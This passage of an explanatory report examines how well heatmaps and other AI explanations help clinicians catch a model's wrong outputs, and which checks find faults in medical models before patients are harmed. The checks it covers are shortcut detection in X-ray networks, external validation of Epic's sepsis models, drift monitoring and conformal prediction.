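Hatherley and colleagues cite the radiologists' gain of 4.7 percentage points in defence of post hoc explanations. They quote Senoner and colleagues' conclusion that people with heatmaps were more likely both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Both were true of the factory workers. Radiologists with heatmaps were more likely to follow correct predictions, but they overruled only 50.8% of wrong ones, compared with 57.7% without heatmaps. The published accuracy figures imply that the software was wrong on only five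 of the 50 X-rays, so this drop could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that heatmaps helped radiologists catch the software's mistakes.

The heatmaps' benefit came entirely from fewer false alarms, since both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions. Without heatmaps, the average radiologist wrongly reported a lesion on about 14 of the 43 lesion-free X-rays, compared with about 10 with heatmaps. This could spare some healthy patients a CT scan.

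In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised this by 2.9 points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The difference between these two drops was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse with explanations to 7.2 points better). They conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but the interval includes a reduction of more than half.

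The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Seeing bone highlighted as evidence about the lungs gave clinicians good reason to distrust the prediction, but many either didn't notice it or didn't know how to interpret it.

Explanations had more effect on the geneticists' confidence than on their diagnoses. After a wrong output, their confidence fell by 0.15 points on a five-point scale with explanations and by 0.06 without. After a correct one, it rose by 0.41 with explanations and 0.30 without. But after wrong outputs, a net 21 of every 100 answers changed from right to wrong in both groups. In a real clinic, a less confident doctor might order a genetic test that would expose the mistake, but the experiment ended with the diagnosis,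 so it couldn't test this. The groups were also small.

### Persuasive explanations and faulty ones

Some explanations are more persuasive than others. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, most of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was wrong on two of them. Some physicians saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the advice, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. When the advice was right, 92.8% of diagnoses were correct with boxes and 85.3% with typical X-rays. When it was wrong, 23.6% were correct with boxes and 26.1% with typical X-rays, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

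The physicians agreed with the advice more quickly when it came with boxes, whether or not the advice was right. They did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed the effect. Since everyone saw some kind of explanation, the experiment cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, also compared explanations only with one another. They had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with a conversational AI system that explained its advice in a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors trusted highlighted text most, found decision trees least demanding and took longest with flowcharts. The format had no significant effect on accuracy, but there was little room for improvement because the doctors chose the correct diagnosis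 from three options 97.5% of the time when the system was highly reliable and 95.5% when it was less reliable.

An explanation can also do harm when the advice is sound. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and compared those doses with a specialist panel's recommendations (*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*).

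| What the clinicians saw | Average difference from the panel's dose | Confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's record only | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| Record and AI dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| Record, AI dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Practice may account for some of it, because the clinicians worked through the same cases in every round, with the rounds in a fixed order and at least a week apart. Their confidence rose significantly over the three rounds, even among senior clinicians, whose accuracy hardly changed.

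In ten cases, He and colleagues kept the AI dose but secretly replaced its explanation with a faulty one, made by shuffling the patient's features and their contributions. The faulty explanations weakened the AI's benefit, measured by a score combining accuracy and confidence, and sometimes reversed it, especially for junior clinicians. So the clinicians were reading the explanations, but a bad one could discourage them from accepting a reasonable dose. Carriero and colleagues warned, using a simulated kidney model, that a faithful explanation that merely looks wrong could do the same.

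He and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the explanations agree with medical knowledge. Specialists reviewed the explanations, and engineers then penalised those that contradicted the specialists' judgement, such as ones in which a fall in blood sugar raised the insulin dose. This increased the share of explanation items that experts judged fully correct from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the dosing model had not changed. If it did raise the dose when blood sugar fell, the revised explanation could hide a dangerous fault from the doctor.

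### Why the results disagree

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies of how explanations affected the performance of clinicians working with AI. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. Differences in task, model and study design probably explain much of the variation.

Explanations seem to work best when clinicians can check what they point to. If a heatmap marks a spot on a circuit board where a component may be missing, a worker can see whether it is there, but if it marks a faint shadow on an X-ray, the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. Radiologists interviewed for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*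 said that explanations highlighting individual lesions helped them spot a wrongly marked lesion, but not a mistake in how the system turned its findings into a cancer stage.

The geneticists' results also depended on how obvious the features in the photographs were. When the features were obvious, seeing the software's output led to 14 more correct answers per 100, with or without explanations. When the features were subtle, it led to 2 fewer correct answers per 100 without explanations and 8 fewer with them. The software may also have been wrong more often on the subtle photographs, which would exaggerate the difference between them and the obvious ones.

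However, clinicians may miss a wrong prediction even when they can see the evidence. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had the whole mammogram in front of them and still accepted wrong grades. A grade is a judgement about what the image shows, so looking again may not show whether it is right, particularly to someone who has just read a suggested answer.

The model's accuracy matters because a more accurate model rewards people for trusting it. On a yes-or-no task, the change in overall accuracy is

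p × (change when the model is right) + (1 − p) × (change when it is wrong)

where p is the share of outputs that are right. For the radiologists, p was about 0.9, so the change was 0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 6.9, or about 8 points. This is larger than the reported 4.7 points because it counts every X-ray equally, whereas Senoner and colleagues gave equal weight to X-rays with and without lesions. If the software had been right only 30% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

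The software was right on 90% of the X-rays, compared with about 79% for radiologists who saw heatmaps. But it missed two of the seven lesions, while the average radiologist missed fewer than one. Relying more on the software would have made radiologists more accurate overall, but they would also have missed more lesions, which is usually a more serious mistake than a false alarm.

Clinicians can also rely too little on a model that is better than they are. In the trial of 50 doctors mentioned earlier, those with access to a language model scored 76%, but Sánchez reports that the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests, though the trial did not test this, that a marked spot on an image is easy to check, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as working out the case from scratch.

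The conclusion also depends on what a study measures. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these 53, 38 reported better understanding or diagnostic accuracy, which seems more encouraging than five in 13. But 22 also reported problems with some formats, such as heavier mental workload or overreliance. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 relied on self-reports.

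More trust is not necessarily a good result. In two studies covered by the scoping review, explanations of incorrect advice reduced clinicians' trust or understanding. The reviewers consider this reduction desirable because it may stop clinicians from accepting the advice.

### Readable models in clinicians' hands

Supporters of interpretable models might reply that these experiments mostly tested approximate explanations of opaque models, and that clinicians would do better with a model whose explanations show how it actually reaches its predictions. The most relevant experiment is in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024). They built a prototype network that sorts electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity, into six classes, including seizures and several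 seizure-like patterns. The network classifies each recording by comparing it with example recordings that the user can see.

Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts, classified the same 100 recordings with and without the model, two weeks apart. Half used the model in the first round and half in the second, so practice should not favour either condition. Their average accuracy was 47% without the model and 71% with it.

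That is a large gain, but the model's predictions could account for most or all of it, because no group saw predictions from an opaque model or from this model without the examples. TechTarget reports that the participants also outperformed people who had used a black-box model for the same task in an earlier study, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers chose recordings on which experts largely agreed. In the full collection, pairs of experts agreed only 52% of the time, so the model might help less with the ambiguous recordings that doctors see in practice.

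The X-ray experiment with 220 physicians gives a small reason for caution about explanations by example. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw typical X-rays as explanations did worse than those who saw boxes. The typical X-rays resemble a prototype network's examples, but radiologists created the explanations by hand, so the result does not show how a real prototype network would perform.

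A fair comparison would give clinicians equally accurate predictions from a readable model and from an opaque one with post hoc explanations, including some wrong predictions from each. None of the experiments described here did this, so the claim that readable models make clinicians better at catching errors is plausible but largely untested.

### Pauses, training and a first independent judgement

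Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can cause overreliance and suggest ways to reduce it. Software could make users wait thirty seconds before seeing its advice, or give their own judgement first. It could also offer several recommendations instead of one, an example of what Cabitza and colleagues call "frictional AI".

Sümer and colleagues had the geneticists give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, but wrong outputs still changed a net 21 of every 100 answers from right to wrong. Committing to an answer first may have reduced overreliance, but it did not prevent it. The study had no group that skipped this step, so it could not measure any reduction. Chu and colleagues gave doctors up to 90 seconds with each patient's notes before the AI advice appeared, and those doctors' accuracy fell by only two points when the advice was less reliable. The early reading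 may have helped, or the cases may have been easy.

In an article by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests other safeguards, including showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. The geneticists' results are not encouraging for the first two, because every participant saw probabilities, and those who saw explanations also had a tutorial on how the explanations worked.

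More thorough training has not solved the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to consult a language model that gave seriously wrong advice in three of six cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those who saw the model's unaltered advice. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

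Researchers should judge these safeguards, like explanations, by whether they help clinicians tell right predictions from wrong ones. A pause that made doctors reject more outputs, right or wrong, would reduce overreliance but also lead them to dismiss correct warnings. With the earlier sepsis model, 40 of every 135 alerts are true, and a safeguard that led doctors to dismiss ten more of the true ones could do more harm than the false alarms it avoided. To test a pause, researchers would have to randomise clinicians to use the same model with or without it, then count how many correct and wrong outputs each group accepted.

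### The missing experiments on forecasts

The argument against black boxes is strongest for forecasts, but most of these experiments concern diagnosis. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 involved diagnostic interpretation, 20 screening or triage, and 26 treatment decisions or planning. Some of the triage and treatment studies used forecasts, such as sepsis alerts, but prognosis was too uncommon to have its own category. In the experiments with circuit boards, X-rays, respiratory cases and faces, the researchers already knew the correct answers.

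Treatment studies are a little closer to prognosis, because the best treatment depends on what will happen to the patient. But they often use expert opinion as the correct answer, as He and colleagues did with insulin doses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* describes a simulation in which physicians treated six patients with sepsis and received AI advice that was sometimes unsafe. The researchers rated the advice as safe or unsafe, and doctors in a pilot agreed with 93% of the ratings. Such an experiment can show whether physicians reject advice that other doctors consider dangerous, but not whether they can recognise a forecast that will prove wrong.

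A wrong output is also harder to define for a forecast, since one patient's outcome rarely shows that a predicted risk was wrong. Researchers could avoid this problem by using a deliberately biased model, as Jabbour and colleagues did. For example, they could double the predicted risk for every patient over 80 and give some clinicians an explanation that reveals the effect of age. If the explanation works, those clinicians should lower the inflated estimates and leave the others unchanged.

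Explanations would probably help less in such an experiment than they did with X-rays, because a doctor who learns that age raised a patient's predicted risk cannot look again to see whether the increase was too large.

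## Which checks catch a faulty model before patients are harmed?

Because clinicians often accept a model's wrong outputs, hospitals need to find its faults before using it in patient care. They can read the model itself if it is interpretable, examine explanations of its outputs, test it on patients from elsewhere, and monitor it once it is in use. Each of these checks has found some faults and missed others.

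### A pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH's. They then tested the network on new X-rays from both institutions and from Indiana University, which had supplied no training data.

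| Test X-rays | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The external test showed that the combined AUROC of 0.931 was inflated. This was a bigger problem than failure in a new place, since the network did about as well in Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80% of those without, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The developers of such a model could therefore find a warning sign without any outside data by testing it within each hospital separately.

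Zech and colleagues confirmed the cause by drawing equal numbers of patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH and varying how common pneumonia was in each group. When it was equally common in both, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from those two sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and only 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two sources but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

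A second network, trained to recognise the hospital, identified more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images correctly. Heat maps of this network highlighted the metal markers that technicians place beside a patient to show left and right. Cropping out the markers would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 squares, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 squares, on average.

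These heat maps explain the network that recognised hospitals, though people often cite them as proof that the pneumonia model relied on the markers. They show that the markers contained information a pneumonia model could use. The experiment with varied pneumonia rates is better evidence that such a model would use it.

A similar shortcut can exist inside a single hospital. Another network always correctly classified Mount Sinai portable X-rays as coming from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

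### COVID-19 models and the limits of external testing

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to see what they learned, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). The COVID-19 images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the others came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

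The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. This external test exposed the fault but not its cause, so DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images, and the image edges. They also trained a different kind of network to redraw healthy X-rays as if the patient had COVID-19, and the reverse. This network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often changed the markers too.

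The researchers then tested whether the markers mattered by swapping them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The swap multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the healthy patient (a log-odds increase of 13.85) and cut them by a factor of about 280 for the other patient. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. This test provides much stronger evidence than a saliency map alone because it changes the suspected feature and measures the effect on the model's prediction.

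DeGrave and colleagues warn that external testing can also miss shortcuts. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both the old and new hospitals, a network could gain accuracy at both by recognising men. They found that networks can identify a patient's sex at outside hospitals, though this does not prove that the COVID-19 networks did so. They conclude that explanations should be required before clinical use.

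Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that may work at almost every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a network might learn to look for drains. It would do well at any hospital that treats collapsed lungs this way, but it would miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Testing the network on another hospital's X-rays would not expose this fault unless someone checked its results separately for patients without drains.

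### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect the markers, since Zech and colleagues had already pointed them out. Explanations may be much less useful to someone who does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by building faults into networks. For example, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the tag to other X-rays made it choose the youngest group more than 85% of the time.

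When the tag was in the image and the researchers knew about it, saliency maps usually highlighted it. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not rely on it, which could lead a developer to reject a sound model. When the shortcut was a blurred background, no saliency method revealed it reliably. When the images contained no tag, as might happen if a developer inspected the wrong sample, the explanations did not clearly show that the model relied on one.

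Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for a network that relied on a shortcut:

| What people saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
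| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Effect of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations had some use, because they made people less enthusiastic about the faulty network. But the median rating of 3 was neutral, and people rejected the network only when they knew about possible shortcuts and saw a measure of how strongly named concepts, such as the tag, affected its output. Doctors looking at X-rays might do better than these participants did with pictures of dogs, because they know which parts of an image should matter, but that knowledge would not help them with a blurred background.

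*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still has to notice it.

Developers can look for shortcuts in the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks designed to respond to only one irrelevant feature, such as an image's sharpness or contrast. If such a network can distinguish patients with COVID-19 from those without it, that feature is a potential shortcut. The method found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available set of X-rays, but found neither in three sets that medical professionals had assembled. It can't rule out shortcuts based on features it doesn't test for.

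### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The shortcuts in X-ray models were hard to find partly because the networks were complex. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, was only a penalised logistic regression, but it was proprietary, which made it harder for outsiders to check. Epic developed it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

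In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published the first widely noticed independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model's AUROC was 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations. It sent alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who developed sepsis (67%), and only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Alerts are supposed to help patients with sepsis who have not received timely antibiotics, but the model identified only 183 of them.

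The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives an explanation for the gap from Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not clinically meaningful. Hospitals that knew this definition could have questioned the reported figure before switching the model on. Kamran and colleagues later found at the same centre that the model also could not identify patients before their doctors did.

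The Epic sepsis model's accuracy also varied between hospitals, with AUROCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72 in a study of nine. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the AUROC was lower where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

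Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled independent tests of several Epic models:

| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
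| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |

The sepsis model was therefore not typical. Hospitals adopted the deterioration model untested early in the pandemic, and it turned out to be about as accurate as Epic reported. In one study of 500 COVID-19 patients, however, its AUROC was only 0.63. Some of the gaps between reported and measured accuracy also reflect which patients were studied. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life model included only cancer patients, and the third, of more than 215,000 older adults, found an AUROC of 0.82.

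A model that ranks patients poorly can still do some good, which an accuracy test alone cannot show. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reports that when its emergency staff could see alerts from Epic's early warning system, patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than those who had usual care.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released the second version, the ensemble of decision trees described earlier, and changed the definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that Sepsis-3 had not existed when the company developed the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had retrained the model on its own patients.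 To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new, more complex version of Epic's sepsis model outperformed the old one at every site, and its AUROC fell only slightly when the researchers excluded scores generated after doctors first suspected sepsis. This is weak evidence that the added complexity helped, because Epic also changed the definition of sepsis, addressed earlier concerns about the model's design and allowed local retraining.

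Most alerts were still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Doctors were also using the model during the tests, so its alerts could have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that count as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when hospitals switched versions.

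By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

### Two AUROCs for the same model

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the second version on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). They got an AUROC of 0.86 or 0.62, depending on how they counted. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays a week has hundreds of scores.

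The higher figure uses one score per hospital stay. This is the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. For the lower figure, the researchers checked every hour how well a patient's highest score from the past two hours predicted whether sepsis would begin in the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results.

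Suppose a patient has a high score on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday evening. The first method counts only Thursday's score. The second counts Monday's score as a false alarm, as a nurse who answered the alert probably would.

The length of the stay also affects the AUROC. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them, while the median stay for patients with sepsis was 6.8 days. Many of the short stays were probably also easy cases. In Dutta and colleagues' study of the same model, the AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, among whom it is harder to tell who has sepsis.

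In Tuttle and colleagues' study, the positive predictive value was 14.5% per stay, or about six false alerts for each true one, and 4% per prediction, or about 24 false alerts for each true one. Both methods are valid, but the per-stay figure better reflects whether the model ever flags the right patients in time, and the per-prediction figure what staff experience when they answer alerts.

The low figure may not apply to every hospital, because Tuttle and colleagues used a version that had not been retrained on local patients. With retrained versions, Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 per prediction for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. The groups also combined the predictions differently, so local retraining may explain only part of the gap.

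The two groups also differ on muting, which silences further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend it because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. A hospital should therefore test the model with its muting rule in place.

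### Testing a model on a hospital's own patients

A hospital cannot rely on results from elsewhere to choose its threshold. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught far fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Some models do work well at other hospitals, as Sepsis Watch's rankings did, but a hospital cannot know in advance whether a model will.

In local validation, a hospital runs the model on its own patients without showing clinicians the output. It should take the precautions described earlier about sepsis definitions and late scores. It should also report results separately for different patient groups and departments, because a single figure for the whole hospital can hide differences between them. Dutta and colleagues found a per-prediction AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

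A small hospital may have too few cases to estimate a sepsis model's sensitivity precisely. If it expects a sensitivity of about 60% and wants an estimate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, it needs about 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² = 369 patients with sepsis. If sepsis develops in 3% of hospital stays, that means about 12,300 stays. A hospital with 3,000 stays a year would need about four years, so it would do better to pool its data with similar hospitals.

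Many US hospitals do at least some testing of their predictive models. In a survey of 2023 practice covered by MedTech Dive, 61% of hospitals that used such models had evaluated them. In 2024, according to Healthcare Dive, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy, 74% checked it for bias and 79% evaluated or monitored it after launch. But fewer did this for all or most of their models, according to ASTP (2025), the government office that ran the 2024 survey, so a hospital counted in the 82% could still be using a sepsis alert it had never tested.

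### Monitoring for drift

A model that passes its tests can become less accurate later as patients and treatments change, which is called drift. Accuracy can also fall when only the way data are recorded changes. Suppose a laboratory starts reporting lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre. Every result becomes about nine times as large, and a model built for the old unit will classify healthy patients as critically ill.

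A hospital can detect this last kind of drift within hours by tracking the average lactate result and the number of alerts, without waiting to see who develops sepsis. Detecting a change in the link between predictors and outcomes takes longer. If 30% of alerts used to be right and only 20 of the latest 100 are, the drop is probably real, since a result that low would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. But by then the hospital has acted on 100 alerts from a worse model. For a five-year cancer forecast, the same check would take at least five years.

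Dutta and colleagues measured the second Epic model's accuracy every week from March to August 2024 and found no drift. Their data included about 240 sepsis cases a week, far more than most hospitals would have. The period was less than six months and did not include a winter, when more patients have respiratory infections.

Measured accuracy can also fall because treatment is working, as in the earlier sepsis example. Wong and colleagues note that this problem has no standard solution.

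### Models that report uncertainty or abstain

Measuring a model's uncertainty might also catch some of its mistakes. One simple method is to train many versions of the model and withhold the prediction when their results conflict. For example, when the ovarian tumour models described earlier put the same woman's estimated risk on both sides of the threshold for surgery, the software could leave the decision to her doctor.

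The second Epic model abstains in a cruder way. On Epic's advice, hospitals ignore its scores during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because early scores were too variable. This avoids unreliable alerts, but at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition in that first hour, before they had a blood count or a usable score. The published accuracy figures exclude these patients. At Michigan, where the share was 30%, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching only about 42% of all cases.

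Other methods come with a mathematical coverage guarantee. The best known is conformal prediction, in which the model gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single answer. Suppose a hospital sets aside the records of 99 past patients and scores each patient's outcome by how unlikely it was according to the model. If the model gave a 5% risk of sepsis to a patient who developed it, the score is 0.95. The hospital sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as a cutoff. For a new patient, the software lists every outcome whose score would be no higher than the cutoff.

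If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, that patient's surprise is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. So there is at least a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest, and if it is, the list includes the true outcome. This works for any model, however opaque or inaccurate, but a poor model has to list both outcomes more often.

The guarantee is an average over patients, which can make it nearly worthless for the people who matter most. In the earlier example of 1,000 inpatients, 50 of whom develop sepsis, software that always answered "no sepsis" would have 95% coverage and miss every case. Developers can avoid this by calibrating separately on patients with and without sepsis, so that the guarantee holds within each group. The results might look like this:

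| Software's answer | Develop sepsis | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| "Sepsis" | 25 | 95 |
| "Could be either" | 20 | 285 |
| "No sepsis" | 5 | 570 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

The answer includes the true outcome for 45 of the 50 patients with sepsis and 855 of the 950 without it, or 90% of each group. Yet only 25 of the 120 patients given the answer "sepsis" have it, or 21%. A doctor who knew about the 90% guarantee could easily take that answer to mean that the patient had a 90% chance of developing sepsis. The software also gives no definite answer for 305 patients, and someone still has to decide how closely to watch them.

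So the guarantee does not give the probability that an answer is right for a particular patient. It does not apply to individual subgroups unless the developers calibrated them separately, and it can fail when the model moves to a new hospital or the patients change. It also does not protect against shortcuts. If the training and calibration X-rays come from the same two hospitals, a network that relies on recognising the hospital will meet the guarantee there but may not meet it elsewhere.

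Many forecasts, such as a 20% risk of dying within a year, leave both outcomes possible, and no method of expressing uncertainty can narrow them down without more information about the patient.

### Faults that appear only in outcomes

The right check can reveal some faults in a model or its past data, but other faults arise only after staff start using the model.

| Fault | Check that can find it before use | Check that can miss it |
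|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the hospital | Testing within each hospital and at new ones | Testing on pooled data |
| It relies on a sign of treatment, such as a chest drain | Testing untreated patients separately, or editing the images | Ordinary external validation |
| It treats asthma as protective | Reading the model | Testing on patients who had usual care |
| It predicts cost instead of illness | Asking what it predicts, then comparing scores with health records | Testing how well it predicts cost |
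| It repeats doctors' suspicions | Reading the list of predictors, or excluding late scores | Testing on all scores |
| The threshold is wrong for this hospital | Silent local validation | Another hospital's results |
| Its accuracy declines later | None | Every test before use |
| Staff ignore it, or act on it in a harmful way | None with certainty | Every test of accuracy |

Post hoc explanations could help with several faults in the upper rows, but mainly after another check has given someone a reason to look. They are probably most reliable when developers follow them with an experiment, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping the markers.

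For the last two rows, a hospital can only limit how many patients a fault affects. For example, it can switch the alerts on in a few randomly chosen wards and compare deaths, treatments and side effects there with those in the other wards before extending the alerts to more wards.
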